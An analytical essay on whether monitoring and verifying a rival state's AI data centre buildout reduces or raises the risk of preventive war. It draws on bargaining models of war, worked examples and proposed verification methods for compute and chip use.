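# Whether verifying AI investment stabilizes rivalry or invites preventive action

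## What it means to monitor a rival's AI buildout, and why states strike early

An AI buildout is investment in the chips, data centers and power supply used to train and run advanced AI. Much of it is visible to other states. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research organization Epoch AI estimated the size of a campus that the Chinese chip developer Huawei has built in Inner Mongolia. They bought commercial satellite images, counted the cooling units on the roofs, and used the heat those units can remove to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. Their estimate for four buildings was 286 megawatts (MW) in total. They also estimated that the chips already running there have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 processors, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the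 capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which they rank as the world's largest AI data center by this measure.

This could reassure an American official, since one of China's largest AI sites is a small fraction of the size of the leading American one, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The official could also pass the images to a military planner, who could use them to choose targets. The Chinese campus consists of nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones, and the density of cooling towers distinguishes the buildings that probably hold AI chips from those that probably do not. The towers are exposed, and the chips cannot run for long without cooling. A Chinese official studying Colossus 2 would find the comparison less reassuring, but could learn just as much about what to target.

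Call the state that builds the investing state, and the state that watches and may attack the rival.

### What a rival sees, and what it might fear

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle can already supply its computers with about 1,037 MW, more than the 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that builders can go from empty land to a working data center in under two years, and Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost at $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. A buildout also depends on infrastructure elsewhere, such as chip factories, power stations and transmission lines, and on the people who design the models.

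Large data centers are hard to hide, but a country's total capacity is still hard to estimate. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data center capacity, AI and otherwise, differed by a factor of 15. Builders' own statements do not resolve much of this uncertainty. In August 2026 the Envision Group opened a campus in Ulanqab with a stated planned capacity of 2 GW (Global Times, *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab*, 2026). Analysts who toured the site the next month described a finished first phase of 120 MW and a plan for up to 800 MW (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). The 800 MW covers only computing hardware, which may explain some of the gap, but cooling and other loads would normally add 20 to 40%, still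 leaving the campus well short of 2 GW.

A state might consider force against a rival's AI buildout because it fears what the rival could do if it alone had AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the threats a foreign government might expect, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and influence campaigns against its own population. The most extreme is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the rival impose its will on other states without fear of retaliation. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could confer such power, but they think the fear of it could still push a government toward war. Karl Mueller argues similarly in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND, that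 leaders' beliefs about how close a rival is to such AI, and what it would do for that rival, matter more to stability than the true pace of progress.

### Why states fight when fighting is costly

Fear alone does not explain an attack, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting. Suppose an investing state and its rival dispute benefits worth 100 a year. The investing state has a 40% chance of winning a war, and the winner would take all the benefits from then on, but the fighting would reduce them to 80 a year. War is then worth 32 a year to the investing state (40% of 80) and 48 to the rival. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives the investing state between 32 and 52. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what could stop rational leaders from agreeing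 on such a division, and found two convincing answers.

One reason states fight is private information. Each state knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and each has a reason to mislead. Weak and strong states alike will claim whatever wins them the best terms, so their claims are worthless as evidence. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast and could have spoiled the attack if they had learned the plan.

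The Japanese dilemma also arises in arms control, where it is called the transparency-security tradeoff. Monitoring that reveals enough to prove a state's compliance may also reveal enough to endanger it.

Learning the truth about an opponent can make war more likely if the truth is bad enough. This would rarely happen if private information were the only cause of war, but *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) points to cases where it did. In the 1930s, Britain was deeply unsure what Hitler wanted and made repeated concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy, and war came as their uncertainty shrank.

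Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger tomorrow cannot bind itself today not to use that strength. In the two-state example, suppose the investing state's chance of winning rises from 40% to 70% next year. From then on it can get 56 a year by fighting and will accept no less in peace. That leaves the rival at most 44, less than the 48 it would get by attacking now. The investing state would gladly promise to keep its demands low, but both sides know it will have no reason to honor the promise once it is stronger.

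It could offer compensation in advance. Suppose it hands over the whole 100 this year, which is 52 more than the rival would get from war. At a loss of 4 in each later year, that gift takes 13 years to wear off, so only a rival that looks a long way ahead will attack. Now let the chance of winning rise to 95%. The rival's share falls to 24, and the gift wears off in a little over two years. Powell's general condition, for states that value the future almost as much as the present, is that bargaining fails when

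Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the investing state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that fighting destroys. With d at one fifth, any rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Nobody in this story has misjudged anything.

The rival may strike early even if it doesn't expect an invasion. As Fearon put it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and it could not have made a believable promise to hold back. Fearon noted, though, that German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it alone.

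Fearon also allowed that disputes over things nobody can divide could cause war, but he found this explanation less persuasive. Powell later argued that such disputes are commitment problems too.

### Preventive action and chosen power shifts

An attack like Germany's is preventive. Preventive action uses sabotage, cyberattack or military force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while preemptive action responds to an attack thought to be imminent. Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone, and whoever waits may die. The gunslingers are under pressure to shoot because moving first gives an advantage. A preventive attacker worries instead that the balance of power is shifting against it, and may have months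 or years in which to act.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish preventive from preemptive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to a race for superintelligence and warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops it. By the definitions above, a strike on a half-finished data center to keep its owner from growing stronger would be preventive. It would be preemptive only if the attacker believed that the owner was about to strike.

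Some power shifts are exogenous, meaning that they happen to states, for instance through uneven economic growth. Others are endogenous, meaning that a state brings them about by choosing to invest. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientist Kocher contrasted Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with Iran. Japan and West Germany were catching up with the United States economically, but they built neither nuclear weapons nor very powerful armed forces, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat. Iran was not catching up, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position toward the United States. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid power shifts are endogenous.

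The distinction matters because a threat can change a decision but not a growth rate. If a rival sees an investment early enough, it can threaten to attack before the investment pays off, and the investing state may then decide not to make it.

An AI buildout looks endogenous, because somebody decides to spend tens of billions of dollars and months of construction pass before the computers run. The term fits less well than it does for a nuclear weapons programme, for two reasons. First, private companies build the data centers in the United States, largely for commercial reasons, so a foreign threat would have to persuade many firms or the government that could restrain them. Patell and Guest add that foreign governments may treat those firms as an arm of the state whether or not they are one. Second, the delay is short. Kocher wrote of nuclear programmes that take many years to produce a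 weapon, while a rival that first notices a large data center when the ground is cleared may have less than two years before it opens.

### Watching with and without consent

Monitoring here means gathering any information about a buildout, whether by agreement or through a state's own intelligence. Verification is monitoring that the watched state has accepted, used to check a declaration or a promise. Both can use satellite images. Epoch AI needs no one's consent to compile the database described in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which draws on satellite images, public permits and other open sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using such images as one way to check future AI agreements.

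A state's consent to monitoring changes both what its rival can learn and the purpose of the monitoring. A satellite operator can photograph a roof but cannot see which chips are beneath it or what they compute. An investing state that admits inspectors can let them see more, and can negotiate what they see, where they go and who receives the results. It has no such control over a foreign satellite or a spy. If verification ends, the rival can still monitor the buildout, but only through its own intelligence services.

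Two opposing claims follow from the theory of war above. The first is that knowledge of a buildout keeps the peace, because hidden investment tempts a state to build in secret and its rival to strike on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro modeled this claim formally, and Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, makes a related argument that the main danger with AI is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The second claim is that the same knowledge invites preventive action, because a rival can learn from it when and where it must strike. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes that a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Accurate monitoring could create that belief as easily as rumor could.

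Early warning is knowledge of when a rival's programme will reach a feared level, whereas targeting knowledge covers where the programme is and what it depends on. Targeting knowledge makes an attack easier or more effective.

Early warning helps a rival estimate Δ, the size of the coming shift in Powell's condition, and when the shift will come. A rival that feared a jump of 40 points next year may learn that the true figure is 10, and relax, or it may learn that its fears were right and that it has eight months. Even then, it has time to threaten or negotiate before it attacks. Targeting knowledge mainly affects d, the share of the benefits that fighting destroys. If better aim lets the rival stop the programme with a smaller strike, so that the conflict destroys a tenth of the benefits instead of a fifth, the shift needed to make war worthwhile drops from 25 points to about 11. That change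 reassures nobody, though it may make a threat to attack more believable and so discourage the investment.

The 286 MW total for Horinger gives a rival early warning, as does the forecast that the last of the four buildings would start operating by December 2026. Knowing which buildings they are and how they are cooled would help a rival choose targets. Cottier and Bye had to locate the cooling equipment before they could produce the total, so anyone who works from satellite images gets both kinds of information. A rival that received only a national total, and had reason to trust it, would get much more early warning than targeting information.

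## Hidden investment as a cause of war

In the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, two states may fight even though both see a shift in power coming. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the shift results from a state's decision to invest, which its rival may fail to notice. There is no war if the rival is sure to notice an investment, but if it could miss one, it sometimes attacks a state that has invested nothing.

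### The order of moves and the conditions for war

The two states divide benefits worth 1 in each of two periods, and they move in this order:

1. The investing state decides whether to pay k for new military capabilities, which will be ready in the second period.
2. The rival looks for evidence. If there is an investment, it finds proof with probability p, the detection probability. If there is none, it finds nothing, so there are no false alarms.
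3. The rival either starts a preventive war, which stops the investment from taking effect, or offers the investing state a share of the benefits.
4. In the second period the rival makes a new offer, which has to reflect whatever military power the investing state now has.

A peaceful offer must match what the investing state could get by fighting, which is w₀ if it has no new capabilities and w₁ if it has them. The rival would get v₀ from a war before the shift, and that war would destroy the remaining 1 − w₀ − v₀. Both states value second-period benefits at δ times first-period ones, where δ is usually a little below 1.

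Investing is worthwhile only if the larger share it brings is worth more than it costs:

δ(w₁ − w₀) > k.

A preventive war is worth its cost only if the same shift is worth more than the war would destroy:

δ(w₁ − w₀) > 1 − w₀ − v₀.

In the earlier two-state example, war was worth 32 out of 100 to the investing state and 48 to the rival, so it destroyed 20. Once stronger, the investing state could get 56, which is 24 more than its current value for war. If the two periods count about equally, a rival that was certain of the investment would fight, because the shift of 24 is larger than the 20 that war destroys.

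War requires both inequalities to hold. A state does not invest if it would gain less than it spends. If the gain exceeds the cost of investing but not the cost of war, the state invests and the rival accepts this, because the shift harms the rival less than a war would.

When the shift is large enough to satisfy both inequalities, the outcome depends on p. Imagine that the rival attacks when it finds proof and otherwise makes an offer. The investing state then keeps its gains only if the rival misses the investment, and it will not invest if

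(1 − p) × δ(w₁ − w₀) ≤ k.

If investing cost 5 in the example, this would hold once p reached about 0.79. From there up to perfect visibility, the rival's threat to attack keeps the other state from investing, so the rival has nothing to find and neither state attacks.

With a lower p, neither state can settle on a single course. If the investing state always invested, the rival would always attack, and the investment would be wasted. If it never invested, the rival would never attack without proof, and a secret investment would pay. What remains is a mixed equilibrium, in which each state acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. (Real leaders do not roll dice. The probabilities can stand for how unsure each side is of what the other will do.)

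Write S for the value of the shift, δ(w₁ − w₀), and C for the cost of war, 1 − w₀ − v₀. Debs and Monteiro show that the investing state then invests with probability

1 / (p + (1 − p)S/C),

that a rival which has found nothing holds back with probability k / ((1 − p)S), and that war breaks out with probability

1 − k / (pC + (1 − p)S).

Some of these wars are mistaken, meaning the rival attacks a state that did not invest. Debs and Monteiro's historical case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. As p rises, war becomes less likely and a smaller share of wars are mistaken.

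Their remaining result concerns how well preventive war works. They let the game run indefinitely and assumed that a war stops the investing state from arming for N periods. A larger N makes war possible in more situations, because a rival will fight for a long respite when it would not fight for a short one. Where war was already possible, a larger N makes the investing state less likely to arm, since the rival needs less suspicion to attack, but the rival attacks without proof just as often. The total probability of war therefore falls, while attacks on states that are not arming become more common.

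The rival could instead pay the investing state not to arm. Debs and Monteiro found that this can fail even when both states are very patient. The rival must keep paying for as long as the investing state is tempted to arm, which gives the rival a reason to attack, because a war would disarm the investing state for N periods without any payment.

### A worked example

The game below is an illustration with invented numbers. It leaves out the bargaining and keeps the choices to invest and to strike.

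- Investing costs 10 and brings the investing state 100 if the rival does not strike.
- A strike costs the investing state 50, whether or not it has invested.
- The rival loses 60 if the power shift happens.
- Striking costs the rival 20 and always ends the programme.
- There are no false alarms.

Start with a rival that strikes only on proof. An investment that escapes detection is worth 100 − 10 = 90, and one that does not is worth −10 − 50 = −60. On average, investing brings

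90(1 − p) − 60p = 90 − 150p,

which is zero when p = (100 − 10)/(100 + 50) = 0.6. Above that detection probability nobody invests and nobody strikes. In Debs and Monteiro's own model, an attacked state loses only its wasted investment, because a peaceful rival would have offered it no more than it could get by fighting. If a strike did no other harm here, the threshold would be 0.9.

Now lower the detection probability to 0.3. A rival that has found nothing will sometimes strike and sometimes hold back only if both cost it the same. Striking costs 20. Holding back costs 60 times the probability that there is a hidden investment, so that probability must be one third. If the state invests with probability q, this means

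0.7q / (1 − 0.3q) = 1/3, which gives q ≈ 0.42.

The investing state must also be indifferent between investing and not investing. If the rival strikes with probability s after finding nothing, a state that has not invested loses 50s on average. A state that has invested faces a strike with probability 0.3 + 0.7s, so its expected payoff is 90 − 150(0.3 + 0.7s), or 45 − 105s. The expected payoffs are equal when s = 45/55, or about 0.82.

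In about 48% of plays (0.58 × 0.82), the rival therefore strikes a state that has not invested. Including strikes on real programmes, it attacks in 84% of plays, and the power shift it fears happens in only about 5%. The investing state loses 41 on average and the rival loses 20. Neither would lose anything if detection were above 0.6, so the investing state has good reason to invite inspectors.

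Other detection probabilities give the following results.

| Detection probability | State invests | Rival strikes after finding nothing | Any strike | Strike on a non-investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 82% | 84% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.59 | 55% | 13% | 41% | 6% |
| 0.6 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Better monitoring reduces strikes throughout, but below the threshold it also increases investment. A rival that watches closely and finds nothing has less reason to strike, so the investing state can cheat more. Much of the benefit comes at the threshold, where the number of strikes suddenly drops by two in every five plays. States that pay for better monitoring may therefore be disappointed if it stays below the threshold.

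### What the peaceful result assumes

The argument for peace above the threshold has five premises: investment is a choice, the rival can tell it from innocent activity, the rival sees it in time, the threat to strike is credible, and a strike would work.

The first premise fails if commercial demand drives a buildout that the government cannot or will not stop. In the worked game, the rival would then strike every time, however clearly it could see the investment, because losing 60 is worse than the 20 it loses by striking.

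False alarms from innocent activity make complete peace unsustainable. Suppose the detection probability is 0.7, safely above the threshold, but one non-investing state in twenty also sets off an alarm. If nobody ever invested, every alarm would be false, the rival would ignore them all, and investing would become worthwhile again. In the new equilibrium, the state invests in about 3% of plays and the rival strikes in about 6%, with two thirds of the strikes hitting a non-investor. If one innocent state in five sets off an alarm, the rival strikes in about 25% of plays. That is still far below 84%, so good but imperfect monitoring retains most of its value. AI is a hard case because much civilian and military investment looks alike.

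The rival also has to make the discovery early enough to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a race between states that hide nuclear programmes and states that look for them, and measures it as the ability to evade detection minus the ability to detect. AI could improve both abilities quickly and unpredictably, so states may not know which side is ahead.

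The two states in Debs and Monteiro's model agree on p, the chance that an investment is detected. But if p is really 0.7 and the investing state believes it is 0.5, that state may miscalculate. If it expects its rival to strike only with proof, it will calculate an average gain of 15, invest, and probably get caught. A rival therefore cannot fully deter investment with intelligence sources it keeps secret. Agreed inspections deter better because the investing state knows roughly what the inspectors can see.

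The threat to strike is credible if the rival would rather strike than live with the shift. States have carried out such threats. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, examined a record that includes more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes. Many of the targeted programmes were officially peaceful and under international safeguards, so neither a civilian label nor inspections reliably protected them. If the prospect of nuclear retaliation raises the expected cost of a strike above 60, the investing state can build in the open and the rival will accept it, so there is still no war, but nothing deters the investment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", but they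 note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

The last premise is that a strike would end the programme. If strikes succeed only half the time, the detection probability needed for peace rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If they succeed less than 40% of the time, even certain detection will not stop the investment, because the state can expect a net gain despite the strike. The rival will strike as long as the success rate is at least a third. Between a third and 40%, the state invests and the rival attacks, even though neither has hidden anything.

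### War over an expected shift

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival is unsure whether a programme exists. In the late 1940s the United States knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb programme, but not when it would succeed. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models this uncertainty about timing. One state already has a new weapon, and in each period the other has a probability λ of acquiring it. The states do not choose whether to pursue the weapon, because Bas and Coe assume that it is well worth its price and that no agreement to forgo it could be enforced.

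Let a be the first state's chance of winning a war now, b its chance once the other has caught up, and c the cost of war to each side in every later period. If the costs are equal, Bas and Coe's condition for war becomes

λ(a − b − 2c) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − a + c.

The left side is what the first state expects to lose in later periods by letting the other catch up. The right side is what it gains, for one period, by accepting everything the other can concede instead of fighting. If its chance of winning would fall from 80% to 40%, with c at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, it attacks once λ exceeds about 8% per period. A large shift therefore causes war only if it is also likely to come soon.

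A preventive attack can happen even when no one is hiding anything. Bas and Coe's example is the Musket Wars in New Zealand, which began in the early nineteenth century when European ships started trading firearms to the northern Maori tribes. Those tribes attacked neighbors who had no muskets. Bas and Coe argue that they did so partly because they expected the neighbors to get muskets soon.

Their analysis of secrecy counts against openness. A weapons programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it advances, so λ rises and the incentive to attack rises with it. If the first state can follow every step, it will know when success is one period away, which is when its incentive to attack is strongest. If it sees nothing, it must spread its estimate of when the programme will succeed over many years. With the numbers above, it would never attack as long as the chance in each period stayed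 below 8%. Concealing progress therefore makes war less likely and gives the other state more time in which its programme might succeed.

Bas and Coe think this happened in 1949. American intelligence agencies had expected a Soviet nuclear test by 1953 and thought one unlikely in 1951 or 1952, so officials who might have favored a preventive war could put it off. Then the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The usual explanations for American restraint are that the country was unprepared for war and that its leaders had moral objections to an unprovoked attack. Bas and Coe reply that the United States completed a large military buildup within two years once it decided to, and could have started sooner. But they accept that the evidence fits either account, so the case shows only that uncertainty about timing may have helped keep the peace.

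Their model also suggests which states would welcome verification. Announcing slow progress convinces nobody, because every state would say the same. If inspectors can confirm the claim, a state whose progress really is slow may need to let them in to avoid an attack, while one close to success has reason to delay them. A rival that understands this will treat a refusal as a sign that the state is close to success.

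Both models can be right about different situations. In Bas and Coe's model, the investing state cannot choose to stop and no agreement can be enforced, so the rival can use its knowledge only to decide when to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's, the rival can use its knowledge to threaten the investing state while that state can still change course. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, combine the two ideas in a model where a state chooses whether to invest and its rival sees both its efforts and its progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival watches and attacks only once success seems imminent. It sometimes waits too long and sometimes attacks by mistake. Better monitoring may also encourage states to seek nuclear weapons, much as it increases investment below the threshold in the worked game.

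Uncertainty about the size of a shift also tends to discourage war. *Arms Diffusion and War* argues that states have little reason to fight over the next military technology when they do not know what it will be, since most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly. *Peaceful Uncertainty* concludes that when states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict.

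### The ambiguous period before advanced AI

Sarah Kreps worries about uncertainty in the "pre-AGI zone", the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI). She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and she argues that a faster, more open approach to it would be safer than a slow, secretive one.

Kreps starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst and arm in response, and striking early can start to look safer than waiting. She points to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI could be worse because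 much of the progress is in code, datasets and private computing clusters rather than in missiles that rivals can count.

Kreps's argument is looser than Debs and Monteiro's. In theirs, a rival can reason perfectly and still attack the wrong state, whereas Kreps worries mainly about leaders who misread each other. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting how a crisis might escalate, but this claim is separate from the case for monitoring and much harder to test.

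Her conclusion assumes that the main governments and companies can observe one another's test results, scale of training and use of computing power, even if the models themselves stay secret. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not. The editors of the collection ask whether competitive pressure would make this openness less likely, which would leave the speed without the clarity. Openness may also reduce safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an earlier model of an AI race in which competitors who know too much about each other's progress spend less on safety, making a catastrophe more likely.

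Kreps's timetable also looks too long. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. A shorter period of ambiguity would leave less time for the miscalculations Kreps fears, but also less time to agree on monitoring.

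A more serious objection is that openness could provoke a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start such a war over it. The danger would grow if openness made it evident that a rival's AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In Bas and Coe's model, the incentive to attack peaks when a state can see that its rival is about to succeed.

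Patell and Guest add that a foreign government becomes harder to reassure as its doubts disappear. It may doubt that AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Each of these doubts reduces what the United States must do to reassure it. If the foreign government were certain that the United States alone would obtain powerful new capabilities, the United States would struggle to make a credible promise of restraint.

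The objection only partly defends secrecy, because a rival can be uncertain about two different things. A rival that doubts AI could shift the balance of power has little reason to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, it thinks S is small. A rival that already believes in a large shift, but cannot tell whether another state is secretly pursuing it, may strike on suspicion. Openness helps with the second kind of doubt but may also remove the first, which discourages attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* reasonably concludes that common knowledge of AI capabilities probably reduces the risk of war, though this is not obvious.

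Some of Kreps's proposed signals are riskier than others. A rival that monitors computing power can learn of an investment while the data centers are still being built, when a threat or an agreement might still change the outcome. Test results are available only once a system exists. If they showed that an intelligence explosion was under way, the rival would get its proof when it had the most reason to attack and the least time to bargain.

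## What monitoring can show about an AI programme

The rival in Debs and Monteiro's model either finds proof of an investment or finds nothing. A real intelligence service watching an AI buildout wants to know four things: how much computing power the investing state has, what the computers are doing, how capable the resulting models are, and what the state intends to do with them. The service can learn a fair amount about computing power without help, but it can only guess at what a data center computes unless the owner cooperates. It can test models it has access to, though experts disagree about what such tests measure, and it cannot observe intentions. But the fears that might lead to a strike are mostly about capability and intentions.

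### How many chips there are, and where

Satellite images give only a rough count of chips. Cottier and Bye studied Horinger building by building, and the top of their range was still almost four times the bottom. National totals are even less certain, because analysts also have to find the sites.

Monitors can estimate the total number of AI chips from sales, without finding the data centers that house them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center processors in 2023. But buyers can resell chips, and owners can rent them to customers in other countries, so a state may be able to use more or fewer chips than it has within its borders.

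Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track chips from manufacture to destruction by checking the location and owner of a random sample. Sampling is efficient if the register of chips is complete. If a state has diverted 10,000 of a million registered chips, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95% chance of selecting at least one that is missing.

Owners could also declare their large clusters. A declaration proves little by itself, but it gives inspectors a list to check. Declarations also reduce false alarms. Without an agreement, a newly discovered data center may belong to an innocent business, but if every owner has promised to declare large clusters, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it is used for.

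### What the chips are doing

Finding a data center says little about its use. Baker and colleagues break the problem into four checks, which apply to any activity that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months:

- The declared work really took place as described.
- The declared work obeys the agreed rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- No large clusters exist beyond the declared ones.

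A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. If three checks would each catch a cheat 95% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time, the overall detection probability is about 0.3, half the 0.6 needed for peace in the worked game. Improving the other three checks would not raise it.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks. They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

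| Layer | What it could establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data produced a given model or output | Some versions are on sale, but they are probably too easy to hack; secure ones may require new chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data that chips exchange fits the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the devices and the analysis need development |
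| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' activity | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Ready to set up; success depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what employees report | Simple and familiar; success depends on how well people lie |
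| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use; other states may find the evidence hard to check |

In the sensor layer of such a system, a developer would declare a training run and give inspectors the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments on separate computers to see whether they get approximately the same results. If they do, the run probably happened. But a developer may be able to fake some records, so inspectors would also need tests for fakes.

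Verifiers still don't know whether the same chips also did other work, so they compare the declared work with readings from the data center. If the chips also ran a large hidden job, the declared work should take longer than expected, the chips should use more power than it needs, or the detailed pattern of power use should not match the declared work.

The developer will not want inspectors to take its model. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis in a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines so that it can trust the results, while the inspected side controls what information leaves the cluster. If that is little more than a pass or a fail, the inspectors can't take much information with them.

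Security features inside the chips would allow smaller margins of error because they record the computation directly. They would also make the inspected state's own chips a source of information about its activities. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced relevant features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot project with Anthropic. However, such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, so a state might have to replace its chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

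On-site inspection supports several of these layers. Inspectors can count chips, check them against a register, and look for signs of tampering with sensors. They learn much less from looking at a running machine. They may also find a violation without knowing whether a government, a cloud company or one of its customers was responsible.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. The hardware layers would take longer, because researchers have to solve the remaining problems before anyone can manufacture and install the devices. Until then, a determined state could probably get around them. Building a large data center can take less than two years, so states that start the research only after a crisis may be too late. They could start this research before agreeing on a treaty. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judge verification methods to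 be one of the more suitable subjects for joint research between rivals (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

### How capable the models are

Even a rival that solved all these problems and knew exactly how much computation went into a model would not know how good the model is. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

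An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, the equipment that Cottier and Bye found running at Horinger could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take less than ten months. If its owners have algorithms as good as Anthropic's, the Horinger campus is therefore more than large enough to train a model of this size, even though it looked reassuringly small beside Colossus 2.

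On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish's statement covered most models, not all, so the most capable ones may have used more computing power. The final training run also accounts for only part of the computing power developers need, since they also need it to find better algorithms. McCandlish still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research.

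A run of 10²⁶ operations falls within Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use, so their methods remain relevant. But small errors now matter more. If sensors at a site with 100,000 H100s leave 5% of the activity unexplained, that is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Baker and colleagues accept that a fixed limit cannot hold indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms make violations easier every year. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while other states prepare defenses.

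A rival might prefer to measure capability directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They would measure it before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Companies could agree on perplexity limits and not pass each one until they understood their models and could monitor them well enough. Mowshowitz (2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

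Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and explaining that they are a poor basis for a limit because they leave out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss (another way of expressing perplexity) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

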